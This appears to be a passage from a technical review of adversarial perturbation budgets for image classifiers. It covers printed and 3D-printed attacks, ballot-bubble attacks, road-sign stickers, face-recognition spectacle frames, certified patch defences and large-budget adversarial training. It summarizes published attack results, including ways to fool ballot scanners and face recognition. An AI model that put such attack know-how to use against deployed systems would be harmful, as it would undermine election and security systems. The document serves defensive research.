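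The second term measures the change after capture, so the method limits the average change at the sensor. A person looking directly at the object, however, sees the change on the object itself. The team had good reason to do this for a three-dimensional object, because the attacker controls a flat file of colours that wraps around the object, and distances in that file are a poor guide to how the object looks from any angle. But a budget taken from such an attack doesn't limit what the attacker may print.

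Planning for more kinds of capture tends to require a larger perturbation. If one δ must fool the classifier under every transformation in a set, adding transformations can only rule out perturbations that used to work, so the smallest one left is at least as large as before. Expectation over transformation requires success only on average, so the increase is likely but not guaranteed. Athalye and colleagues report that an image needs a smaller perturbation to stay adversarial under rotation of up to 30 degrees than under rotation, shifting and rescaling together.

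Three-dimensional objects generally need larger perturbations than flat images. The team's average distance per pixel was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 flat images and 5.9 × 10⁻³ for 200 simulated objects, about a hundred times as much. The images and the values of λ also differed, so viewing angle may not explain the whole gap. Despite the larger perturbations, the classifier chose the intended wrong class in 83.4% of random captures of the objects, compared with 96.4% for the flat images.

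The team then 3D-printed two of the objects and took 100 photos of each from many angles. The classifier classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photos and correctly in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. The printer reproduced colours with large errors, which the attack had to allow for. The team expects that a more accurate printer, or a better model of this one, would have allowed smaller perturbations.

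Some of the perturbations in the study are noticeable, but the authors judged that every object or image remained identifiable as its original class. By their impression, then, the attacks meet semantic consistency but not always invisibility. Planning for different captures also has a limit, because no single perturbation works for all the possible captures if they vary too much.

### How many attacks a phone camera removes

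Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio perturbed photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, without allowing for how the images would be printed and photographed. They printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page. Software then used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten and crop the pictures.

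"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" uses the destruction rate as its main measure. Among images that the classifier got right when clean and wrong when perturbed, this is the share it gets right again after the perturbed images are printed and photographed. The paper tests three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, a version that repeats it in small steps, and a version that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

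| Attacks lost after printing and photographing | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps to least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Larger perturbations survive better for the first two attacks. The pattern is less regular for the third, which the small samples could explain. Each setting used 102 random photographs, and the accuracy figures suggest that each single-step rate is based on only about 35 to 50 images.

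The most effective attack on digital images is the least effective after they are printed and photographed. At 4/255, the least-likely-class attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 9.8% before printing. After printing and photographing, accuracy was 75.8% on the attacked images and 76.8% on clean images put through the same process. The single-step attack is much cruder, but at 16/255 it reduced accuracy to about 36% both before and after printing.

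The paper's explanation is that repeated steps find subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. This is supported by a second experiment, which used only images on which the attack had already succeeded on screen with at least 80% confidence. That selection ought to have helped the attacker, but for the ordinary repeated-step attack at 16/255, the share of successful attacks that failed once printed and photographed rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. High confidence on screen is therefore poor evidence that an attack will work on paper.

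According to the paper, these figures are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because none of the attacks took the camera into account. The team stopped at 16/255 because they thought changes up to that size look like slight noise at most, but they didn't test this on viewers.

### Ballot marks on screen and on paper

The two ballot studies bear most directly on the budget because they test attacks before and after printing and assess how visible the changes are. Each image is a greyscale picture of a single bubble, 40 by 50 pixels. The attacks are advanced versions of PGD, which the 2025 team had to modify because the models gave misleading gradients. In both studies, a small network called a denoiser makes each scan look more like the original file before it goes to the classifier.

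In the 2025 study, Mahmood and colleagues looked at the perturbed bubbles themselves and judged changes of up to 8/255 unnoticeable on screen and up to 16/255 unnoticeable on paper. They tested six models on 500 blank bubbles: a support vector machine (SVM), which is a simple linear classifier, three convolutional networks (SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and two newer networks called vision transformers (Twins and CaiT). At 16/255 on screen, all six had a robust accuracy of zero, so each of them read every blank bubble as filled. Printing changed this a great deal for some models and not at all for one:

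| Accuracy on blank bubbles | Screen, 8/255 | Paper, 8/255 | Paper, 16/255 | Paper, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0 | 0.226 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.136 | 0 |
| Twins | 0 | 0.842 | 0.844 | 0.836 |
| ResNet-20 | 0 | 0.984 | 0.962 | 0.804 |
| VGG-16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.812 |
| SimpleCNN | 0.450 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A larger perturbation can go unnoticed on paper, but printing also destroys much of it. An attacker whose perturbation must go unnoticed can use 8/255 on screen and 16/255 on paper, so the fair comparison is between the first and third columns of figures. By this comparison, printing helps the attacker against CaiT and hurts the attacker against Twins, ResNet-20 and SimpleCNN. It makes no difference for VGG-16, which the attacker can't fool either way, or for the SVM, which always fails.

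The SVM result matters less than it seems, because the SVM also misread about 15% of unaltered blank bubbles after printing, and the team considers it too inaccurate for real use. Twins read every clean print correctly, but its accuracy is about 0.84 at every perturbation size from 4/255 to 64/255, a pattern the team calls unexpected. A perturbation sixteen times as large would normally cause more errors, so something else about those prints or scans may be involved.

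### How much larger a printed attack has to be

The 2026 study by Kamal and colleagues covers four of the six models, retrained on more realistic stray marks. It reports combined accuracy on 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles, so an accuracy of 0.5 can mean that the model misread every blank bubble and read every filled one correctly. The authors say this is common.

Their results can be used to estimate how much larger an ℓ∞ attack must be to work once printed. The next table gives the smallest budget they tested at which accuracy fell below 0.65. If the model still reads every filled bubble correctly, accuracy below 0.65 means it misreads more than 70% of the blank ones.

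| Model | On screen | On paper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 8/255 | 16/255 | 2 |
| SVM | 4/255 | 16/255 | 4 |
| VGG-16 | 8/255 | 64/255 | 8 |
| ResNet-20 | 4/255 | 64/255 | 16 |

The ratios are rough, because each budget tested in this range is double the one before, and the study tested none below 4/255. But the ratios differ so much that no single multiplier could convert a digital budget into a printed one.

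Let r be the largest unnoticeable change on paper divided by the largest on screen, and let k be the ratio in the table. Paper helps an attacker who wants to go unnoticed only if r is greater than k. The 2025 team judged r to be 2. At that value, the two effects of paper cancel out for CaiT, and paper favours the defender for the other three models.

If a voter inspects the ballot, the budget at the source should cover any change the voter would fail to notice, whether or not current attacks can exploit it. That budget should be larger than for a digital image, because people miss more on paper than on a screen. The usual argument also recommends a larger budget for physical attacks, but it wrongly bases this on their need to survive capture rather than on what the voter would miss.

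### What the experts could see on paper

For the 2026 study, six election security experts looked at printed examples and chose the largest perturbation they considered unnoticeable for each attack and model. The study then used the most common choices for all models: 16/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2, 20 in ℓ1 and a single pixel in ℓ0. The 2025 team had chosen the same ℓ∞ value by looking at its own prints.

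The experts agreed less than it seems, since only 10 of their 24 ℓ∞ judgements were for 16/255, while 9 were lower and 5 were for 32/255. Their answers also depended on which model the attack targeted. For CaiT, all six experts chose 4/255 or 8/255, so the shared limit of 16/255 is higher than any of them accepted for that model. Mahmood and colleagues had also noticed clearly visible patterns in their CaiT images, which they attribute to how the model processes them.

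The lower limit for CaiT matters because CaiT was the only model that seemed easier to attack after printing. At 8/255, its accuracy after printing was 0.974 in the first study and 0.970 in the second. If the experts are right about what a voter would notice, a hidden ℓ∞ attack on CaiT mostly fails once the image is printed.

An ℓ1 attack on CaiT still succeeds. Five of the six experts accepted an ℓ1 size of 4 for this model, and at that size its accuracy on printed images was 0.746. If all the errors were on blank bubbles, CaiT misread about half of the blank ones. A defender who set only an ℓ∞ budget would miss this attack.

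The experts chose from a series of examples at increasing sizes, rather than taking a visibility test of the kind described earlier. They also knew what to look for, which most voters don't. A budget of 16/255 is therefore probably too small for a defender who relies on voters to reject anything larger. In five judgements, a specialist who was looking for changes accepted 32/255, and an ordinary voter would presumably miss more.

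Printed size may explain part of the difference between screen and paper. At 200 pixels per inch, a printed bubble is about 5 by 6 millimetres. A monitor with 100 pixels per inch would show the same image twice as wide without enlarging it.

### Why the strongest norm changed

As mentioned earlier, the ranking of the attacks changed after printing. At the sizes chosen from the experts' answers, ℓ1 did best on paper against every model except the SVM:

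| Accuracy, screen → paper | ℓ∞ = 16/255 | ℓ2 = 2 | ℓ1 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.500 → 0.583 | 0.500 → 0.552 | 0.500 → 0.603 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.000 → 0.946 | 0.500 → 0.708 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.000 → 0.989 | 0.000 → 0.971 |
| CaiT | 0.500 → 0.540 | 0.498 → 0.503 | 0.499 → 0.501 |

Most of the evidence for this change comes from VGG-16. For CaiT, ℓ1 and ℓ2 differ by two bubbles in a thousand. ResNet-20 scored 0.971 under the ℓ1 attack and 0.976 on clean prints, so no printed attack in the table had much effect on it.

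A plausible reason for the VGG-16 result is that an ℓ1 attack concentrates its change in fewer pixels. A pixel that turns from white to dark grey gains many dots of toner, while one that darkens by 16/255 gains about two, which dithering can easily rearrange. The ℓ0 results fit this explanation. When the attacker could change 20 pixels by any amount, VGG-16's accuracy was 0.500 on screen and 0.594 on paper, so most of the attack's effect survived printing.

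Kamal and colleagues looked for an explanation in how accurately the printer reproduces each perturbation. They computed the root mean square error (RMSE) between the perturbation in the file and the one in the scan, which was 0.062 for the ℓ∞ attack. The paper doesn't state the pixel scale, but it must be 0 to 1, because on the 0–255 scale the error would be less than a tenth of one grey level, which is too small for an office printer. The ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 is 0.063 on the 0–1 scale, so the typical printing error is about as large as the largest change the attacker could make to any pixel.

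The one-pixel attack has an error of 0.054. Changing one pixel out of 2,000 from black to white gives a root mean square change of only 0.022, so most of that error must come from printing and scanning rather than from losing the perturbation. Printing and scanning presumably account for much of the 0.062 error too, so it doesn't show that printing erased the perturbation, even though erasing it completely would give an error of at most 0.063.

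The error also doesn't predict which attacks work. It was 0.069 for the ℓ1 attack, higher than for ℓ∞ or ℓ2, although ℓ1 worked best when printed. An attack's success depends on whether the part of the perturbation that survives still pushes the classifier in the intended direction, which a pixel-by-pixel average can't measure.

### What a better-prepared attacker would change

Each study used one black-and-white office laser printer and one scanner. Mahmood and colleagues point out that commercial offset printing adds less noise, and a compromised ballot printer might well have such equipment. More of the perturbation would then reach the scanner. The visibility limit would also need a new test. Speckle from dithering helps hide the change, so a cleaner print might make it easier to see.

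The attacks, like Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's, also weren't designed for printing. Neither study used expectation over transformation, which is meant for this situation. The high accuracies on printed images therefore show that these models withstand attacks designed for a screen. An attack designed for printing could do considerably better with a perturbation of the same visible size.

The denoiser makes it harder to tell how much of the protection comes from printing and scanning. It slightly blurs the scan as it removes the dithering, so it may also remove part of the perturbation. These models need it, though. In the 2025 study, ResNet-20 read more than 99% of clean printed bubbles correctly with the denoiser, but only 76% without it. The attacks didn't account for the denoiser either, and Mahmood and colleagues suggest that future ones could. An attacker who knew how it worked could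 look for perturbations that pass through it.

Until someone runs those attacks, a defender shouldn't reduce the budget to account for the part of a perturbation that printing destroys. The budget at the source should be the largest change that goes unnoticed on the real print. The scanner provides extra protection, but a better attack might remove it.

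## Limiting stickers, patches and other visible changes

Printing an image and photographing the print can wipe out a small change spread over the whole image. An attacker can avoid much of that loss by changing a small area completely, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. A limit on the change to each pixel can't describe this attack, because the sticker replaces the colours underneath it and leaves the rest of the sign unchanged.

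A patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels, or 2.4% of the area, but it can turn black pixels white. The table compares the largest change such a patch can make with the largest change that the usual 8/255 budget allows.

| | 5×5 patch | 8/255 on every value |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 | 8.7 | 1.74 |
| ℓ1 | 75 | 96.4 |
| Pixels changed | 25 | 1,024 |
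| Mean change per value | 6.2/255 | 8/255 |

The patch is 32 times the usual budget in ℓ∞ but within it in ℓ1. An ℓ∞ budget that includes every such patch has to be 1, which also lets the attacker replace the whole photograph with another. Limiting the number of changed pixels (ℓ0) describes a patch better, but a budget of 25 pixels lets the attacker scatter them. There are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 pixels from the image and only 784 positions for a 5-by-5 square, so a classifier has to withstand far more under the ℓ0 budget than against a single sticker.

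### Writing a budget for a patch

A patch budget limits where the attacker can change the image. Let M be a mask, a grid with 1 wherever the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and let p hold the patch's colours. The classifier receives

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defence for classifiers that list several objects in one image, defines the budget as a set of permitted regions and lets the attacker put anything inside them. For a physical attack, the budget has to settle four things:

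- the largest area, as a share of the image or of the object
- the permitted positions, such as anywhere in the picture or only on the sign itself
- the permitted shapes, and how many separate patches the attacker may use
- the permitted colours, which may be every colour or only those a printer can reproduce

Changing a small area of an image can change what it shows. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, or 2.6% of the image. Those pixels wouldn't necessarily fit inside one square, but a well-placed sticker on a speed-limit sign might turn a 3 into an 8. A label test for a patch budget should therefore put patches on the features that distinguish classes. If people then see a different class, the defender has to reduce the area or exclude those positions.

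### Spectacle frames, a toaster patch and graffiti

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) tested printed spectacle frames against face-recognition networks. In digital images, they could fool the networks every time by changing the whole face by an average of 1.7 grey levels per pixel. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, so they considered such small changes impractical and confined the attack to the frames.

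The frames covered about 6% of the face image, much like real glasses. Three of the researchers each wore them to try to avoid recognition by two networks. In five of these six trials, the network misidentified the wearer in at least 97% of the photos. In the sixth, the frames never worked, perhaps because the wearer was the only person with glasses in that network's training photos. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, worked in 80% of his photos but were more conspicuous. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates of 88% to 100% in four trials and about 16% in the other two. The team took all the photos indoors at a fixed distance, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the frames would work against a street camera.

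The printer also limited the colours. The team printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. That set is specific to one printer and one camera, so a defender who doesn't know the attacker's equipment should allow every colour.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a patch that works on scenes the attacker has never seen. In one demonstration, a network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch beside the banana, the network classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. They note that a patch meant to work on any image and in any position has to be much larger than a change tailored to one image, which can be as small as one pixel, or 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image. The patch also had some effect on a phone app that they hadn't used to design it, but only when it filled a significant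 part of the picture.

The patch and the banana are both plainly visible. Most people would presumably still call the picture a banana, but a budget that allows any content in the patch also allows a small photograph of a real toaster. The image would then show two objects, and a dataset with one label per image doesn't establish which answer is right.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) limited the attacker to the surface of the road sign, because the background changes as a car approaches. The stickers were shaped to resemble graffiti or abstract art. In tests from positions 5 to 40 feet away, a classifier for 17 types of US sign read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 67% of positions with the graffiti lettering and 100% with the abstract stickers. In video from a moving car, the abstract stickers succeeded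 in 84.8% of sampled frames. Against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of positions and 87.5% of frames.

The team cropped every image by hand to match the views used in designing the attack. With roughly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the intended wrong answer about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another group found that the stickers didn't fool leading object detectors, which have to locate the sign as well as classify it. Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their attack later fooled such detectors.

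### The areas that certified defences cover

A certified defence proves that no patch within the budget, even one from a future attack, can change the classifier's answer on a given image. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly with such a proof.

*CertMask* (2025) evaluates this for square patches covering 1%, 2% or 3% of an ImageNet photograph and 0.4% or 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, at any position and with any content. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses 2% for ImageNet and for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and 2.4% for CIFAR-100. It also tries patches up to 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of a 224-by-224 image. Both papers take their main sizes from earlier work, so patch budgets have become customary, much like 8/255.

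Guarantees weaken as the patch grows. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) presents a method for proving that the correct class stays among the classifier's top k answers. For one photograph of a marmot, the method guarantees that the correct class ranks first against a patch 16 pixels wide, in the top 4 at 48 pixels, and in the top 11 at 80 pixels. Two older methods certify no images at 96 pixels, and the new one stops certifying images when the patch covers close to a fifth of the image.

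Traffic-sign classifiers are hard to certify against even a small patch. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers different parts of the image in turn so that at least one cover hides the whole patch. Its proof requires the classifier to give the right answer under every pair of covers. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, for a patch covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser certifies only 1.7% of GTSRB images with one network and 4.8% with another. Ordinary networks often misread a partly covered sign. Training them to handle such images raises the figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

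An image without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable. The improved networks reached 80.9% and 85.7% accuracy under an actual patch attack. However, that attack targeted the undefended networks, so a better one might lower their accuracy further. The paper tested only digital patches, on 2,000 images, and each image needed 666 passes through the network.

In a 32 × 32 pixel image, a 2.4% budget allows one sticker 5 pixels square. If a stop sign 76 cm high fills the image, that sticker is about 12 cm square. If the sign fills only half the image's height and width, the same budget allows a sticker about 24 cm square. A defender should therefore set the maximum sticker size in centimetres and convert it to pixels for the tightest crop the system uses.

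These certificates wouldn't cover the early physical attacks. The spectacle frames had at least twice the usual certified area, and because they stretched across the face, a square containing them would be much larger. The road-sign attack used several stickers, but the certificates apply to only one square.

The usual certificate starts from a clean image and covers patches that someone might add, but after deployment an image may already have a patch. *MRCert* (2026) ran PatchCleanser on images that already had a patch 16 pixels wide. PatchCleanser certified none of the adversarial ones, while MRCert's own method certified some. A certified accuracy of 60% on clean test images therefore doesn't mean that an operator can verify 60% of the images from the road.

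### Visible changes that raise no alarm

Visible changes such as glasses and graffiti could be judged by a third standard, looser than invisibility but stricter than semantic consistency. Under this standard, a change must be unsuspicious, meaning that people can see it but still assign the same class and have no reason to act on it.

The standard matters when viewers tolerate ordinary marks but would respond to an apparent attack. A guard will admit someone in thick-framed glasses but may stop someone with a painted face. Sharif and colleagues similarly note that heavy makeup might defeat a bank's cameras but would attract bystanders' attention.

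Tong and colleagues try to quantify this with their separate budgets, which allow larger changes to the background than to the main object. They check that the background stays unobtrusive with DeepGaze II, a network that predicts where people will look. The main object usually fills 50–60% of the image, and in most of their tests it kept more than 90% of the predicted gaze after the attack. An ℓ2 version of the attack, with limits of 2 on the object and 20 on the background, cut the accuracy of a conventionally trained robust network to below 10%. The test set had only 100 photographs.

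The proposal fits digital images better than the physical attacks that inspired it. Spectacle frames and road-sign stickers lie on the main object, where the proposal's limit is strictest, and a person with a few stickers can't alter the background. People may also look at graffiti and ignore it because it is common.

In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) added one pattern, resembling turbulent warm air, to infrared aerial images to try to make the change look natural. Their nominal ℓ∞ limit was high, at 100/255, but the pattern's mean change was about 3.4/255 and its peak was 87.6/255. It changed the predicted type of scene in 48.5% of images, averaged over five models. In a smaller comparison, the success rate rose from 12.9% at a limit of 20/255 to 42.2% at 100/255 and 59.7% at 200/255. The team kept to 100/255 because stronger patterns looked less natural.

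A nominal limit can be about thirty times the typical change. The mean wouldn't make a safe budget either, because a mean change of 3.4/255 allows an attacker to turn 1.3% of the pixels from black to white. Someone judging such a budget needs the limit, the peak, the mean and a description of the permitted patterns.

The evidence that the pattern looks natural is weak. The pattern's correlation with a simulated airflow pattern was 0.893, but the method builds the perturbation from that same simulation. Without the part of the method that rewards resemblance, the correlation was still 0.844. The team tested the attack only digitally and has not shown that real heat sources could produce the pattern.

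### Whether anyone can measure suspicion

A test of whether viewers can see a change has a right answer, because the tester knows which image was changed. Whether the change looks suspicious depends on viewers' expectations and jobs, and asking them if it does encourages them to say yes. Tong and colleagues accept that there is no universal notion of suspiciousness. Published judgements are loose too. For example, the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls the brightly coloured toaster patch "arguably inconspicuous".

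Researchers have mostly used substitutes for measuring whether a change worries people, such as predicted gaze or resemblance to a natural pattern. These are easy to compute and compare, but a gaze model doesn't measure whether the viewer is worried. Eykholt and colleagues' comparison with graffiti is more persuasive because drivers pass real vandalized signs every day. It still assumes that people would treat the adversarial stickers the same way.

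Brown and colleagues avoid the problem of deciding how noticeable a patch may be. They point out that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that people who notice a patch may take it for art. In those cases, the criterion is semantic consistency, meaning that the change must preserve the image's correct label.

A defender who does need to measure suspicion could test how often people report altered signs. Road inspectors, for example, could review photographs of clean signs, signs with ordinary graffiti and signs with adversarial stickers, without being told that the study concerns attacks. The stickers would count as unsuspicious if the inspectors reported them no more often than the graffiti. If inspectors reported 5% of the signs with graffiti and 10% of those with stickers, the difference would equal two standard errors with about 220 viewings of each kind. The result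 would apply only to similar inspectors and places, since a sticker that blends in on a vandalized street may stand out on a clean one.

Without such a test, a budget based on semantic consistency is safer. It covers every unsuspicious change, because by definition those changes don't change the label a person would give the image. But it also requires the classifier to withstand some stickers that an inspector would have removed.

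## Training a classifier for a larger budget

A defender who accepts visible changes usually needs a larger budget than the customary one, and a network trained for that budget makes more mistakes on images that nobody has attacked. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained the same small CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and at 16/255, using several methods. They measured its accuracy on clean images and under a strong 100-step gradient attack:

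| Method | Training budget | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 15.77% |
| Standard adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.63% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.64% | 10.10% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.41% | 15.18% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.68% | 22.93% |

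With standard adversarial training, the larger budget raises accuracy under the 16/255 attack by 11 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 16. If every attacker uses the full 16/255, the network trained at 16/255 makes fewer errors overall only when at least 60% of its inputs are attacked, and few systems face that many attacks.

TRADES trains a network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar probabilities for a clean image and its perturbed copy. Raising the training budget to 16/255 worsens all three figures, even accuracy at 16/255. One possible reason is that TRADES trains on perturbations chosen to change the predicted probabilities. Addepalli and colleagues consider this a weaker attack than directly raising the classification loss.

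### A frog that looks partly like a deer

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to a conflict between how perturbed images look and how they are labeled. In their example, a perturbation of 16/255 makes a photograph of a frog look partly like a deer, but the network must still learn to label it "frog". The network then has to give less weight to features that distinguish frogs from deer, which it needs to classify ordinary photographs.

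The conflict gets worse as training succeeds. The team illustrates this with an artificial task borrowed from Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature matches the human label about 90% of the time and thousands of weak features are each shifted slightly towards the right class. A classifier that averages 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.03 with a standard deviation of 1, is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse all these shifts and make the classifier almost always wrong, without changing the feature people use. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature instead, so an attacker has to change that feature, which also changes the class people see.

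The paper divides CIFAR-10 budgets into three ranges:

- At 8/255, perturbations are imperceptible and the human label stays the same, so the network should never change its answer.
- At 16/255, some perturbed images look unchanged and others look partly like another class.
- At 32/255, the changes are plainly visible and often alter the label, so the team sees no practical use in robustness there.

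In the middle range, an ideal network would change its answer if and only if people change theirs. On images that people can't label, any answer would be acceptable.

The ranges come from looking at examples, and the lowest one extends too far, since Bartoldson and colleagues later found photographs that no longer match their labels after perturbations within 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues use a smaller limit, 4/255, for SVHN, a set of photographed digits, because many of its images have little contrast.

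### Starting from a network that is already robust

Besides label conflict, another obstacle is that adversarial training from random starting parameters stalls when the budget is large, as Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*. On MNIST, the training loss barely falls at budgets above about 0.35, and they saw the same problem on CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture, optimizer, learning rate or attack settings made little difference.

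Their solution is to train at the usual budget first, then continue for five passes through the data at the larger one. Starting from an ordinarily trained network doesn't work. To see why the starting point matters, they plotted the loss along a straight line from the starting parameters to the final ones. From a random start, the curve is smooth and bowl-shaped at small budgets but not at large ones, so gradient descent may never reach good parameters. When training starts from the robust network, the curve is close to bowl-shaped even at the larger budget.

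On CIFAR-10, the method makes larger budgets trainable but doesn't make them cheap:

| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Attack at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Training for 32/255 gives up 54 points of clean accuracy for a result only slightly better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

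Addepalli and colleagues tried the method on their own network at 16/255. Compared with standard training from scratch, it raised clean accuracy from 64.93% to 72.04% but lowered accuracy under the 16/255 attack from 26.73% to 23.01%. The better starting point therefore recovered less than half of the clean accuracy lost by training at the larger budget.

On MNIST, the network of Shaeiri and colleagues, trained at 0.3 and then 0.4, keeps 98% clean accuracy and scores 90% under attack at 0.4. But people give most carefully edited digits a new label at 0.4, so a network that scores this well is probably insensitive to changes that people see.

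Shaeiri and colleagues also trained a network with a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. Its accuracy appeared to reach 80% under the attack used in training. A longer attack with smaller steps reduced that to 30%, and a different version of PGD reduced it to 14–20%. A falling training loss therefore doesn't show that a budget is reasonable.

Raising the budget gradually, by 0.01 per pass, worked on MNIST, with 91% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. None of the gradual schedules tried on CIFAR-10 worked, as the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

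### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues did get a growing budget to work on CIFAR-10, as part of a method that tries to treat label-preserving and label-changing perturbations differently. They call it Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, or OA-AT, where the oracle is the source of the human label. With a final budget of 16/255, it works as follows:

1. For the first quarter of training, attacks stay within 4/255. The budget then grows in a straight line and reaches 16/255 at the end.
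2. Until the budget reaches 12/255, the network learns to give each perturbed image the same class probabilities as the clean one.
3. Beyond 12/255, the program alternates between two kinds of training step. One kind uses perturbations meant to preserve the label. The attack raises the classification loss but pays a penalty for any increase in LPIPS, the learned similarity score, and the network again learns to match its answer on the clean image.
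4. The other kind uses perturbations that may change the label. The attack searches as far as 24/255, and the program then cuts the result back to the current budget. The network learns to match a blend of its answers on the clean image and on the 24/255 image.

In symbols, the attack in step 3 looks for the δ that maximizes

L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ)

and the target in step 4 is

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ̂)

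where f gives the network's class probabilities and δ̂ is the perturbation found at 24/255. As the budget grows from 12/255 to 16/255, λ rises from 0 to 1 and α falls from 1 to 0.8. (The paper's main text describes α as rising, but the appendix gives these values, and they fit the purpose of the method better.)

Suppose the network gives a clean photograph 90% for frog and 2% for deer, and gives the 24/255 version 10% for frog and 80% for deer. At α = 0.8, the target is 74% for frog and about 18% for deer. OA-AT therefore reduces the conflict with the old label but doesn't remove it, because frog still has the highest target probability even if everyone would now say "deer".

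Step 2 has a similar weakness. The team justifies ordinary training up to 12/255 by saying that perturbations in this range are imperceptible, but in the same paper they describe CIFAR-10 perturbations as imperceptible only up to 8/255.

### What the method gains

The main comparison is with adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, the strongest earlier method in the paper. AWP perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training, and OA-AT builds on it. At similar clean accuracy, OA-AT did somewhat better under attack:

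| Network and method | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Gradient-free attacks at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% |
| Small network, OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% |
| Larger network, AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% |
| Larger network, OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% |

The larger OA-AT network also resisted ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks better than its AWP counterpart, although it was trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations. OA-AT training took about as long as AWP training, a little over seven hours for the small network on one GPU.

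To see which parts of OA-AT matter, the team removed them one by one. These figures are for the small network:

| Version | Clean | Gradient attack at 8/255 | Gradient attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255, labels ignored | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% |
| Growing budget, labels ignored | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% |
| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |

"Labels ignored" means that the program uses neither the LPIPS penalty nor the blended target. The growing budget accounts for 5.5 of the 8.6 points gained in clean accuracy, so most of the improvement does not depend on human labels. Adding the penalty and the blended target brings another 3.1 points, far more than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was below 0.2.

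Those two parts lower accuracy under the 16/255 gradient attack. The team accepts this because such attacks often change an image's true label, and a network that predicts the new label is marked wrong. Their main test at 16/255 instead uses Square and RayS, which they consider label-preserving. Both attacks query the network repeatedly without using its gradients. Under Square, however, the full method scores 31.16%, slightly below the 32.01% of the version that ignores labels. The evidence therefore supports the claim that OA-AT recovers clean accuracy at a large training budget, but not that it withstands more label-preserving changes than a growing budget alone.

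### The network's answer in place of the human label

OA-AT's biggest weakness is that no person labels the perturbed images. Asking people during training would be far too slow, so Addepalli and colleagues use the network's own prediction on the 24/255 image in place of a human label. They reason that large perturbations designed against a robust network tend to look like the class the network predicts.

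This is plausible, and Gaziv and colleagues' 60% success rate at steering people towards a chosen class supports it to some extent, although their noise was larger. But using a stand-in that is wrong 40% of the time would still train the classifier on many wrong labels. The match is much worse at 8/255, where most of Bartoldson and colleagues' panel chose the network's wrong class on only about one in nine of the attacked images that the network misclassified.

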